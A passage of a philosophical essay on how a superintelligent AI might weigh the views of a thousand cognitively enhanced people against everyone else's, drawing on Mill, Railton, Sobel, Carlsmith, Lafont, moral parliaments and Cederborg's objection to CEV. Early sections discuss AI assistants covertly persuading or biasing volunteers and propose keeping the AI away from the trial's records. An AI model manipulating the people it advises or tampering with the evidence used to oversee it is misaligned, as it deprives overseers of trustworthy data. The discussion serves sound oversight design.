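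A better check is to randomly assign different AI systems to separate groups of volunteers and keep the groups apart until they have answered. If 88% of the people using one system favour lasting changes and only 62% of those using another do, at least one of the systems is influencing its users. Systems differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

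But agreement between the groups wouldn't show that the AIs hadn't misled them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models from different companies, none of which was told to persuade. The models had very similar effects on people's opinions. Perhaps all six gave people good information, or perhaps similar training had given them similar biases. If AIs do share biases, four of them could lead four groups of volunteers to the same mistake.

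The project therefore needs a comparison with people whom no AI has influenced. Hewitt and colleagues made such a comparison using deliberative polls. On 65 proposals that people had already discussed with one another, they found that talking to an AI generally moved opinions in the same direction, although only the human discussions brought people's views closer together. For the thousand, the project could enhance some volunteers who then work only with other people, provided the enhancement is biological. If the enhancement consists of working with an AI, every enhanced person will have been exposed to its influence, and the 8 points will combine the effects of better reasoning with those of the AI's persuasion.

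In that case, the project could at least find out how far an AI can move them. It would tell the volunteers that some assistants may be instructed to take a side, then secretly instruct one group's assistant to argue for lasting changes and another's to argue against. If support ended at 88% in the first group and 60% in the second, the volunteers' opinion would depend heavily on which side their assistant took, and 75% support under an ordinary assistant would be poor evidence of anything. The project would have to undo the effect afterwards, which seems feasible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI argue people into conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed the change.

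Slowing the assistant to human speed for one group would test whether the volume of its claims persuades people. If the slower group were less convinced, that might also be because they had learned less, so researchers would have to check the accuracy of the extra claims the other group received.

The project can also inspect the AI's answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by the Princeton research centre CITP, had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions, twice with the chatbot's memory of them on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer for slant. The same method would show whether an assistant tailors its account of lasting changes to what it knows about each volunteer.

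Showing people what the AI has been told to do also gives some protection. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions were less persuaded on all 60 issues tested. However, an aim the AI picked up in training wouldn't appear in its instructions, and a volunteer who read them and found nothing wrong might trust the AI more.

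Whichever checks the project uses, the AI under test shouldn't draw the lots, summarise the volunteers' answers or know which conversations belong to the trial. An outside survey organisation should hold the original answers, including those from before the procedure, where neither the AI nor the enhanced can alter them.

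## When changed values are better judgement and when they are drift

In the example trial, enhancement raised support for lasting changes to the mind by 8 points more than a year of study did. Even if the project has ruled out group pressure and a manipulative AI, and is confident that the procedure itself changed people's views, the unenhanced still have to ask whether that change gives them any reason to follow the enhanced. The thousand enhanced people may have noticed something everyone else misses. Or their values may have drifted, meaning they changed in a way their earlier selves would have no good reason to accept as an improvement.

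Changed values are easiest to judge when the change comes from learning a fact. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If she found out and lost interest, nobody would call it drift, and a friend in the same position could learn from her. The change is much harder to judge when an enhanced person believes the same facts as before but now wants something else.

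### Judges who have known both conditions

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. The better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them prefer, and if they disagree, the majority decides. If a fool disagrees with Socrates about whose life is better, Mill thought, it is only because the fool, unlike Socrates, doesn't know both sides of the question.

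The thousand look like ideal judges of this kind, since they have had both ordinary and enhanced minds. If 950 of them would refuse to go back, Mill's method seems to show that the enhanced condition is better.

But Mill also required his judges to be equally able to enjoy both pleasures. He needed this condition to deal with people who love noble things when young and sink into idleness later. They have known both ways of living, and he said they choose the worse one because they have lost the capacity for the better. The same condition disqualifies an enhanced person who can no longer value ordinary life. For example, a man who loved singing in his village choir might hear every wrong note after the procedure. He would remember those evenings but be unable to enjoy another one. His refusal to go back would show that the choir is no longer good for him, but it would be very little evidence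 about whether it is good for the other singers.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a case in which the judges seem to lose nothing. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss regularly come to regard that bliss as the highest good, because their brains receive such a strong reward. They have experienced life both inside and outside the machine. One could say that they are addicted, or that they have discovered how good the experience is. Asking them won't settle which description is right, because they would all choose the second.

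*Utilitarianism* compares pleasures, but the thousand would be comparing whole lives. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on whether she prefers it to another life. If so, the AI should ask both enhanced and unenhanced people how their own lives are going. An enhanced woman's horror at the thought of living like her unenhanced sister isn't evidence that her sister's life is bad.

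Reversible enhancements allow a better version of Mill's test. If the enhancement is a drug or an AI assistant, volunteers could alternate several times between a month with it and a month without it, and say each month which condition they prefer. A preference for enhancement that persists in the months without it would be some evidence for enhancement. If people prefer whichever condition they are in, their answers don't favour either.

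### Advice from a better-informed self

Mill's judges report what they prefer for themselves. The philosopher Peter Railton relies instead on the advice of a better-informed self. He holds that what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she looked at her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call such accounts ideal advisor theories. The advisor's own tastes don't matter. A fully informed Fred might long to work on difficult mathematics and still want the actual Fred, who hates mathematics, to go fishing.

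A designer can borrow this idea by having the AI ask an enhanced woman which rules she would want if she were going to wake up tomorrow with her old mind, rather than what she wants now. She would then have to consider that, with that mind, she might not see through an employer's offer of a free loyalty treatment.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that judging lives by fully informed preferences is unworkable. A fully informed advisor would have to know what every possible life is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of the others. In one of his examples, what life is like for many Amish people depends partly on having little experience of any other life, so an advisor who has already been a banker and a surfer can't experience it as they do. She could if her memory were wiped first. But she would need her memories back to compare the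 lives, and she would then be judging the Amish life with knowledge that many people living it don't have.

Sobel also suggests that an advisor used to near-perfect faculties might see her actual self much as people see someone with severe brain damage, and conclude that that self would be better off dead. Enhanced people could easily come to pity the unenhanced in this way, and might then judge the worth of unenhanced lives poorly even while wishing those people well.

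Sobel's argument leaves some comparisons possible. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of his paper, a commenter imagines Alice spending a day reading a good book while Bob is beaten up by angry baboons. We can tell which day is better without having lived both. Comparison is difficult when lives have different merits, such as a life with unbreakable loyalties and a life in which every tie can end.

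Connie Rosati (1995) objected that full information might turn the advisor into someone whose opinion the original person has no reason to care about. How people respond to an experience depends on their character, and enough experiences change their character. Suppose a shy woman can find out what is good about fame only by becoming someone who loves crowds. If this new person recommends fame, the shy woman can reasonably reply that she was asking about her own life. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces such theories to the intuition that the ends we use to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. That requirement becomes harder to meet as information changes the advisor more.

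### Whether improvement has a single endpoint

Carlsmith takes this worry to an extreme by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" has full information, and he wants to create vast, intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to someone with an ordinary brain. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that would be a mistake of ridiculous severity. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. That doesn't tell him whether the process showed galaxy Joe something precious or led him astray.

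Carlsmith examines the view that a thing is valuable for a person because she would value it after the right kind of improvement. On this view there are no independent facts about what is valuable, so a process can't be judged by whether it leads people to them. Some other test has to distinguish improvement from brainwashing, and Carlsmith can't find one that fully works. Full information isn't enough, because people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. A person's present opinions about how to improve herself may conflict or be mistaken. Her approval afterwards is too easy to produce, since anyone who could brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him approve of the change.

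The order in which the thousand meet people could easily affect their views. Suppose half of them spend their first months with people who regret a permanent loyalty, and the other half with people who treasure one. By the end of the year both halves have met the same people, yet 60% of the first half and 90% of the second favour lasting changes. Nobody has made a factual or logical mistake, but the overall figure of 75% would partly reflect an administrator's timetable.

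Carlsmith still thinks broad agreement among the people he might plausibly become could be worth following, even if they differ on much else. Hardly any of them, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. He also trusts an imagined self more when that self is only a little wiser than he is. A commenter on the essay suggests moving in small steps, with each improved self approving the next, and Carlsmith calls this a reasonable idea.

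Many small changes in values can add up to a large one. Suppose a project enhances people in ten stages, and the people at each stage would endorse 95% of the next stage's values. If approval falls by the same proportion with each further stage, the people at the beginning would endorse only about 60% of the final group's values, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. Some people should therefore stay behind at every stage, and the unenhanced should get to judge the final group directly.

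### An improved version of somebody else

In ideal advisor theories, the advisor is a better version of the person she advises, which gives that person a reason to listen to her. Fred's enhanced neighbour reasons better than he does, but she may not share his wish for the diamond, so he doesn't have the same reason to listen to her. Railton's advisor is also defined as wanting what is best for the person she advises, which a stranger may not want.

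A stranger's advice is more useful if she was once much like the person she is advising. An enhanced Catholic farmer who cares about his land and his parish is a fair stand-in for the wiser selves of many other Catholic farmers. So the AI could match each unenhanced person with the enhanced people who most resembled her before the procedure, in opinions as well as traits, and look at how their views changed. This would be more informative than a count of what the thousand now want. But a thousand volunteers would provide only one for every 8 million people, so many matches would be poor. The woman who thinks that remaking the mind is a desecration would have no match, because nobody who shared her conviction had the procedure.

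Carlsmith thinks of a person as surrounded by possible advisers, including better versions of herself and of other people, and says she decides which of them to heed. On his view, even her own improved self has no automatic authority over her. An enhanced stranger can hardly have more, though she could still choose to follow one.

### Lafont's objection to citizens' panels

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) raises a similar difficulty for citizens' panels, whose members change through discussion rather than surgery. Lafont describes these panels as an attempt to combine a filter, the information and debate that turn raw opinions into considered ones, with a mirror, the random selection that makes the panel resemble the public. People who want panels to make binding decisions hope to have both, so that the decisions are better than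 the public's and still count as the public's own, but Lafont argues that this is impossible.

If a panel deserves power because it makes better decisions, there is no particular reason to prefer ordinary citizens to experts or to leave out well-informed foreigners. It is also hard to explain why the unfiltered public should keep voting in elections. If the panel deserves power because its members are like everyone else, the trouble is that they soon change, since the filter is meant to change their minds. The better it works, the less the panel mirrors the public. Lafont thinks the members would be usurpers if they claimed to speak as the people when the people disagree with them. She adds that their usurpation would be harder to spot than a politician's because they did resemble the public at first.

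A panel that mirrors a divided public is itself divided, even before any of its members change their minds, so its majority can't resemble everyone in that public. Lafont writes that someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. For the same reason, they can't trust a panel's majority until they know which side it took, and by then they are relying on their own judgement.

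Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference "blind" when a person has no reason to expect the decisions to match those she would make herself, given the relevant information and time to think. She can know nothing about the subject without deferring blindly, as long as she has some reason to expect a match. Choosing her guide with care and being free to dismiss him later don't guarantee that she has such a reason. Lafont compares the freedom to dismiss him to authorising a dictator whom people may remove later, which doesn't make the country a democracy. Her comparison counts against the earlier idea of letting people delegate their say to the thousand and withdraw it whenever they like.

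Suppose a fair lottery picks a thousand people, 400 of whom favour allowing lasting changes. After enhancement 700 do, because 300 of the 600 opponents have changed their minds. Those 300 changes of mind show that enhancement had an effect, and they are also why the group no longer mirrors the public. An unenhanced opponent can see that half of the people who started with her view have abandoned it and half still hold it. She doesn't know which half she would have ended up in, so if she follows the majority anyway, she is deferring blindly.

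Lafont also thinks that bypassing the public is unwise. The political theorist Philip Pettit proposed letting a commission that includes ordinary people control criminal sentencing, because politicians can exploit public anger after a horrible crime. Lafont replies that no politician could easily bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most people there have a settled view against it. She argues that informing only a small group would leave everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. She would have panels challenge public opinion instead of replacing it. When a representative group changes its mind after careful study, the public has a reason to reconsider the question, and a minority that already held the group's new view can cite the change as evidence against the majority.

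### What her critics reply

Lafont's 2020 article responds to several critics. Robert Goodin argues that deference isn't blind when a person has used her own judgement to decide whom to follow. For example, she might accept majority decisions because she believes a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees about that case, because the person's reason for deferring is that the decisions tend to match her own values. Lafont disagrees about someone who accepts majority decisions because they are likely to be correct. Correct decisions could conflict with everything he values, and Lafont thinks he could obey them but couldn't make them his own. If he learns only that editing human embryos is permissible, he doesn't know whether that is because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so he can't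 tell what else he ought to accept.

Her distinction helps explain why it is safer to follow the thousand on some questions than on others. A patient takes the pills her doctor recommends because the doctor is usually right about pills and they both want her to recover. People could rely on the thousand in the same way about the side effects of deleting jealousy, but they share no such aim with the thousand when the question is whether loyalty should be permanent.

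André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose a compromise. People could accept a panel's recommendation without much checking when it confirms what they already think, but should look into the arguments when it contradicts their views or when the panel's vote was close. Lafont finds this sensible, but points out that people who follow this advice will mostly be making up their own minds.

James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people accept a panel's decision more readily if they see its members as like themselves. Lafont answers that acceptance doesn't make a decision legitimate. She also notes that the survey respondents wanted members who resembled them in the trait relevant to the issue, not just ordinary people.

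Lee argues in *Empowered Mini-Publics* that the members of a binding panel remain ordinary and accountable rather than becoming an elite. That is plausible for a nurse who gives up six weekends and then returns to her ward, but less so for the thousand, whose minds would be changed permanently. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a commentary on the dispute, instead defends binding panels on the grounds that politicians can pick the advice they like from a panel that only advises. An AI could do the same, but making the thousand's advice binding would give it a stronger motive to influence them.

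Lafont's definition allows a better reply. Deference is no longer blind once a person has some reason to expect a match, and the rate at which people change their minds could be such a reason. If 540 of the 600 opponents, rather than 300, had changed their minds, an unenhanced opponent would have grounds to think that she would have done so too, provided that those who changed were like her in the ways that matter. She would also need evidence that the procedure had improved their judgement, because a treatment that dulled all attachment to tradition could also convert 90% of opponents.

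### Whether enhanced people stay like the rest of us

How likely drift is depends partly on how much enhancement changes what people care about. *Why would making humans smarter help?* predicts that modest enhancement would change this very little, since the smartest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Enhanced researchers also wouldn't have to keep their minds intact while growing millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect the usual trouble with getting people to serve their institution's aims, which they say matters far more when those people are building a superintelligence.

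Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. In his view, people are already known to be selfish and to want power and status, and having power tends to make them worse. Researchers can read much of an AI's reasoning, and they can pause, copy, retrain or restore an earlier version of it, but they can do none of this to a person. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, so a project would have to check each one from scratch. Millidge thinks people can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that humans have some special access to human values.

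In reply, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* argues that people's values change fairly smoothly as their minds change, so a decent person should still be decent after a small change. Enhancement would also happen slowly enough for others to think about each step, and enhanced children would grow up in ordinary families and schools. One commenter would tolerate 1% of enhanced people being psychopaths because the rest could deal with them, though among the thousand that would mean ten psychopaths with a say over the AI.

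According to the same reply, enhanced people might form their own state and kill everyone else, which would be very bad, but the result would still be a human future, and that is important. This may persuade someone choosing between enhanced humans and AI as humanity's successors, but it gives the unenhanced no reason to obey. The whole dispute is about which kind of mind is safer to create, and people with normal human motives can still drift, since favouring one's own group is one of those motives.

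Agar thinks the difference between radically enhanced beings and ordinary people is itself dangerous. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) summarises his argument in *Humanity's End* (2010). The argument rests on what Agar calls species-relativism, the view that people's values depend on what kind of being they are, so they have no reason to want experiences that would turn them into another kind. Agar argues that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Even if they were kind, ordinary people would be living under a power they couldn't understand.

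The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the book also criticizes, suggested that some things might be valuable for us even though we could enjoy or fully grasp them only after becoming posthuman. Agar objected that dogs have a far better sense of smell than people, but nobody thinks people should therefore adopt dogs' values, so people shouldn't adopt the values of superior intellects on that basis either. In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom agreed that a thing isn't valuable just because some posthumans would value it, and added that posthumans may be mistaken about values, as we may be. His concession considerably weakens the case for deferring to enhanced people simply because they can perceive or understand more.

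Hughes, whom the book also criticises, thinks the danger Agar described is real but will come from machine minds rather than from enhanced humans. He argues that human enhancement is gradual, and that neither eyeglasses nor antidepressants created a new species with separate interests. A woman who gets a neural implant for dementia still votes and is somebody's daughter. Democracies can also regulate enhancement, because enhanced people arrive one at a time through medical systems.

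Hughes adds that billionaires are already the hostile posthumans whom Agar feared, since their money gives them extraordinary powers and they see their interests as separate from other people's. This example undermines his own reassurance, because billionaires have ordinary brains and families. If they have grown apart from everyone else, power alone was enough to cause it. A thousand people directing an AI that could reshape the world would have more power than any billionaire, even if they were only mildly enhanced.

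### Signs of improvement and signs of drift

No single test separates improvement from drift, but some evidence is better than the enhanced people's satisfaction with their new values. The best sign of improvement is that the change corrects an error the earlier self would admit. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would give it up if she realised she only wanted to impress a friend. An enhanced volunteer who discovers something like this about herself can explain it, and people who knew her before can judge whether the explanation is plausible.

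We can't ask the enhanced volunteers' earlier selves, but the thousand volunteers who studied for a year without enhancement are a close substitute, because the trial assigned people to groups at random. In the example, 330 of the unenhanced volunteers still oppose lasting changes, and the project could have them hear the enhanced volunteers' arguments. If 80 of them change their minds, support in the unenhanced group rises from 67% to 75% and the gap closes, which suggests that the enhanced volunteers found reasons other people can share.

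If only five change their minds, the enhanced people may have drifted, or their reasons may be too difficult to follow. The project could then break the argument into short steps and have different people check each one. The argument should pass if it is merely long, but if it depends on a feeling produced by the procedure, it will fail at the step where the feeling comes in.

A second check is whether enhanced people still understand what they gave up, as Mill required of his judges. Enhanced supporters of lasting changes could each write the best case they can for a ban, without AI help. The project would mix their essays with essays by people who do want a ban, and ask other opponents to pick out the impostors. If the opponents do no better than chance, the enhanced still understand the view they gave up. If the opponents catch nearly all of them, the enhanced have probably lost some of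 that understanding, and nobody should treat them as having weighed both sides.

How people's values changed also matters. Carlsmith considers counting it against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked for any idea, whatever its content. A drug that made people agree with whoever was speaking would fail this test. But much ordinary love of home and family would fail it too, because a child who had grown up in another town would have loved that town instead. Failing the test is therefore a reason to look more closely at the change. Passing it doesn't prove much, since some harmful ideas might take hold because of their content.

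Agreement between separate groups is more convincing when the groups had little in common. Suppose one group began with 90% in favour of lasting changes and another with 10%. They used different methods of enhancement, never met, and both ended near 75%. A procedure that made people like altered minds couldn't explain why the first group's support fell. If support in each group had instead risen by 8 points, to 98% and 18%, a shared side effect would be a likely explanation. Similarly, a commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* would be happy to hand the future to about ten enhanced clones of himself, but would edit different genes in each so that they didn't all go wrong in the same way.

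Some evidence suggests that discussion alone doesn't usually ruin this kind of comparison. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls, looking for group dynamics that pull people away from what they would think with unlimited information and reflection, and calls its findings reassuring. But the people in those groups had ordinary brains, not enhanced ones. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that one harmful idea might take hold of every version of a person on the way to full information, in which case they would all agree on a mistaken view.

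The unenhanced should also be suspicious if the enhanced conclude that enhanced people should have extra votes or first claim on the AI's time, even if the arguments sound good. A conclusion that disadvantages the enhanced is more credible, such as that nobody with an altered mind should serve as a judge until other people have found a way to check their reasoning. But someone who wants power may make a small sacrifice to win trust, so the project should keep a record of everything the thousand recommend. Where the two groups' interests conflict, good judgement should lead the thousand to favour the unenhanced fairly often. If 38 out of 40 such recommendations favour the enhanced, self-interest is the more likely explanation.

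## What to do when the two groups still disagree

Suppose the enhanced volunteers pass the checks. They still understand what they gave up, separately enhanced groups agree with one another, and many of their recommendations go against their own interests. But 75% of them favour allowing lasting changes to the mind, compared with only 40% of the public. The AI can't avoid the question, because leaving the law unchanged also decides what people may do.

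### Explaining the conclusion

The thousand can start by telling everyone else what they have found. How far this can succeed depends on what Yudkowsky calls "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain an improved self's wish to the person as they are now. He distinguishes three ranges:

- **Short distance.** The person would readily agree once someone explained it, as Fred would if he learned that the diamond was in box B.
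- **Medium distance.** The person would need a long education and a lot of argument, but would then find the conclusion obvious in hindsight.
- **Long distance.** The person finds the conclusion incomprehensible. It doesn't outrage or annoy them, because they can't make anything of it at all.

Yudkowsky thinks people who act on behalf of others should normally do only what those others would readily agree to once it was explained. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. His reason is that people are unreliable at working out what others would want, and too ready to interfere for others' own good. Yudkowsky allows an AI to go further, but the thousand enhanced people are still people, and nothing in his reasoning extends that permission to them.

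Some of what the thousand know about lasting changes, such as the side effects of deleting jealousy, is probably at short distance. A claim that employers would soon demand unbreakable loyalty from their staff might be at medium distance, and a trial in one town could make it easier to believe. But if the thousand say that altered minds can enjoy something ordinary minds can't conceive of, explanation won't help.

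Yudkowsky proposed that when a conclusion comes from humanity's distant future selves, it should be easier to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Steering humanity towards one narrow future rules out nearly all others, which preventing one narrow thing does not. A prohibition therefore needs less agreement and can rest on warnings from more distant selves.

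This rule is hard to apply to the thousand's main recommendation, which is a permission. They could present it as a prohibition, since it forbids the AI to enforce a ban. But the permission might lead to a world of permanently altered people, which nobody could undo. A designer should therefore ask how many futures remain possible after a ruling, however it is worded. By that standard, a five-year ban is more cautious than a permission.

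Yudkowsky took these rules out of CEV's starting design before he finished the essay. He worried that if every large change needed wide agreement, humanity might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He thought the rules might still have a place in the starting design if they didn't prevent change, and that humanity could later choose to live under them.

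Making warnings expire could keep the benefit without the inertia. If the thousand say that an action would be a disaster but can't explain why, the AI could hold off for a year while they look for an explanation. If they haven't found one by then, the hold would end unless the unenhanced chose to extend it.

### Requiring both groups to approve

Under dual approval, the AI acts on a proposal only if majorities of both the enhanced and the unenhanced accept it. If 75% of the enhanced but only 40% of the unenhanced accept it, the proposal is blocked. The thousand enhanced people then have a strong reason to explain their position. If the project presents the arguments on both sides to a random sample of unenhanced people, and support in the sample rises to 52%, the proposal passes.

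A 52% majority would be very thin. With 1,000 people in the sample, the margin of error is about 3 points, so true support could easily be below half. The project would need about 2,400 people to reduce the margin of error to 2 points. It should also ask participants again some months later, since much of the change in opinion at the Dallas deliberative poll had faded after ten months. Even if the 52% is accurate and lasting, it describes what the public would think after hearing the case. Most people won't have heard it, and 60% of them may still oppose the rule when it takes effect.

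Ireland has avoided that last problem by having a citizens' assembly deliberate first and then putting the question to all voters. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* credits this approach with three successful referendums, a record no other country has matched. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* notes that the assembly and the public agreed closely on abortion. In the assembly, 64% voted for abortion without restriction, and 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change that allowed for it.

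In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with about 68% and 74% voting no, although a citizens' assembly had considered both subjects. This may be partly because the public and the assembly were judging different texts. JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) reports that the assembly had called for stronger language on women's rights. The law professor Laura Cahillane said that many people had warned the government its wording was confusing. An AI that redrafts a proposal after one group has approved it could cause the same problem, so both groups should vote on identical wording.

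Dual approval also tends to preserve existing law. National Magazine's *Breaking the democratic deadlock* reports that about 58% of voters in British Columbia backed an assembly's plan for electoral reform in 2005, but the plan failed because the government had required 60%. Requiring majorities in two separate groups can make change even harder than requiring one large majority.

A more basic objection is that dual approval lets a majority of the thousand, as few as 501 people, block anything that 8 billion others want. Like the contributors' check, this veto goes well beyond stopping provable mistakes. A designer could avoid it by requiring both majorities only when the AI proposes to act on the thousand's advice. The unenhanced could then adopt a rule that the thousand dislike.

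### Bargaining as though a lottery would decide

A proposal that fails in a yes-or-no vote might pass after bargaining. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an imaginary parliament that a person could use when unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins.

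The delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide the outcome gives large groups a reason to bargain with small ones. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory she finds most likely favours the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. But eating the pie is seriously wrong under some of her theories, and eating the clams is seriously wrong under one, so the delegates for those theories will make concessions to keep those dishes out of the lottery. The parliament probably settles on the curry, which hardly any delegate would have put first.

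Arbital suggests that CEV could use such a parliament to settle disagreements between people. Suppose 40% of the delegates support lasting changes and 60% oppose them. They might compromise by allowing the changes after a five-year wait and forbidding employers to ask for them.

| Outcome | Value to supporters | Value to opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted permission | 1 | 0 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 1 |
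| Five-year wait, with limits on employers | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under ordinary majority rule, the opponents would pass the ban. If they think a lottery will decide, however, voting for the ban has an expected value of only 0.6 for them, and holding out for permission has an expected value of 0.4 for the supporters. Both groups do better by voting for the compromise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a similar example, in which animal welfarists and deep ecologists each get a guaranteed value of 60 if they compromise and an expected value of 50 if they fight for control.

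These gains depend on a compromise that both sides value highly. If each valued the five-year wait at only 0.3, they would do better to take their chances without it, and the majority's ban would win the vote.

The parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of the delegates rank the ban first, the wait second and permission last. Another third rank the wait first, then permission, then the ban. The rest want permission most, but prefer a clear ban to a bureaucratic wait. Two-thirds then prefer the ban to the wait, two-thirds prefer the wait to permission, and two-thirds prefer permission to the ban. If the AI put these choices to the parliament in pairs, it could determine the winner by choosing the order of the votes. As Newberry and Ord point out, the inconsistency disappears if the parliament settles every question in one enormous decision, but no person could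 work out what it would decide. An AI might be able to, though the public would then have to trust its answer.

Bargaining doesn't settle how much weight the enhanced deserve either. If seats are proportional to population, the thousand enhanced people hold one eight-millionth of the seats, and the other delegates can ignore them. If they get half the seats because they are wise, the designer has assumed the answer to the disputed question. The enhanced might also be better negotiators, so the AI would have to give every person an equally skilled delegate.

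### When a few people want to harm the rest

The AI researcher Thomas Cederborg identified a more dangerous fault in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Because the delegates believe a lottery will decide, each group has to consider what every other group would do if it won. This is called a random-dictator baseline because it is as though, without a deal, one randomly drawn voter would get their way.

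Suppose 1% of humanity sincerely wants to make everyone else permanently devoted to their creed and miserable in its service. To the other 99%, that outcome is worth −100. The best future they can imagine is worth 1, and a future with nothing good or bad in it is worth 0. Even if the 99% agree completely among themselves, their expected value without a deal is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

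The 1% chance of disaster lowers their expected value by 1 unit, which is as much as they could gain in the best case. They would therefore do slightly better to accept a future worth 0, in which the 1% controls all the world's resources and agrees in return not to enslave anybody's mind.

The more harm a group wants to do, the more it can demand. If the creed's rule were worth −1,000 to everyone else, the 99% would expect about −9 without a deal, so they would accept a future almost that bad. A smaller group can get the same result by wanting something worse. For a group of 8,000 people, a millionth of humanity, an outcome worth −1,000,000 to everyone else would be enough.

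In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and calls it more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. The objection applies much less to Bostrom's original parliament. Cederborg explains in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the moral theories one person finds plausible rarely call for hurting each other, but among billions of people, some are certain to want to hurt others.

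The obvious fixes cause other problems. If delegates know that the majority will simply win, the fanatics lose their advantage, but a united 51% can then do whatever it likes to the other 49%, even if it barely cares about the outcome. Real majorities hold back partly because oppression takes resources and might start a civil war. A majority with an all-powerful AI would face no such risk.

Another fix would limit the parliament to options that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that with billions of people, no option would qualify. A single person who sincerely thinks unpunished heretics make the world worse can rule out every future that leaves heretics unpunished. Doing nothing also makes somebody worse off, so the AI would have no acceptable action.

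Cederborg suggests counting a wish about what happens to another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of counting it. Fred would then have a say in which of other people's wishes about him the AI counts. This removes the threat in the example as long as nobody interprets "well-being" very strangely. But the founder of the creed may believe that permanent devotion will save Fred's soul, and someone has to decide whether that counts as concern.

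The suggestion also affects the question of lasting changes. If a woman wants nobody to remake their own mind, her wish is about other people, and the AI must consider it if it counts as concern for their well-being. Otherwise, the AI can ignore it whenever those people disapprove, and her side has lost most of the argument before the bargaining starts. A designer who adopts the suggestion should admit that it favours individual freedom.

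Changing what happens when bargaining fails may be simpler. If the AI then left current law and everyone's current rights in place, fanatics could not win concessions by offering to give up something terrible. But people who do badly under current law would bargain from a weak position, and they could reasonably object to being disadvantaged by an accident of history.

### When trade between values works

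In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to share one accurate view of what is good, even with superintelligent advice. They are fairly hopeful, though, about bargains between people who want different things, in which a minority that has reached the right view trades with everyone else.

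Trade works best when the parties care about different things. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, because nearly all the owners would rather have the money. If Annie and Bob each care more about what the other does than about their own habit, Annie might agree to stop littering if Bob starts recycling. A single outcome can also satisfy two sets of values. If one group wants people to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, both might be happy with a society of wise, blissful people. Advanced AI could help by finding such bargains and making contracts that nobody can break.

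People with very similar values can find it harder to trade. If Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing but worship different gods, neither can offer the other much. Trade is also hard when each side wants as much of the same resource as it can get, for its own very specific purpose.

The two groups could probably settle some of their disagreement about lasting changes by bargaining. A man who opposes the changes out of fear of his employer might agree to allow them if strict labour laws were part of the deal. A supporter who only wants to delete her own jealousy loses nothing by agreeing to those laws. But someone who thinks remaking the mind is a desecration probably wouldn't agree to let others do it, whatever she was offered, and offering her money might insult her.

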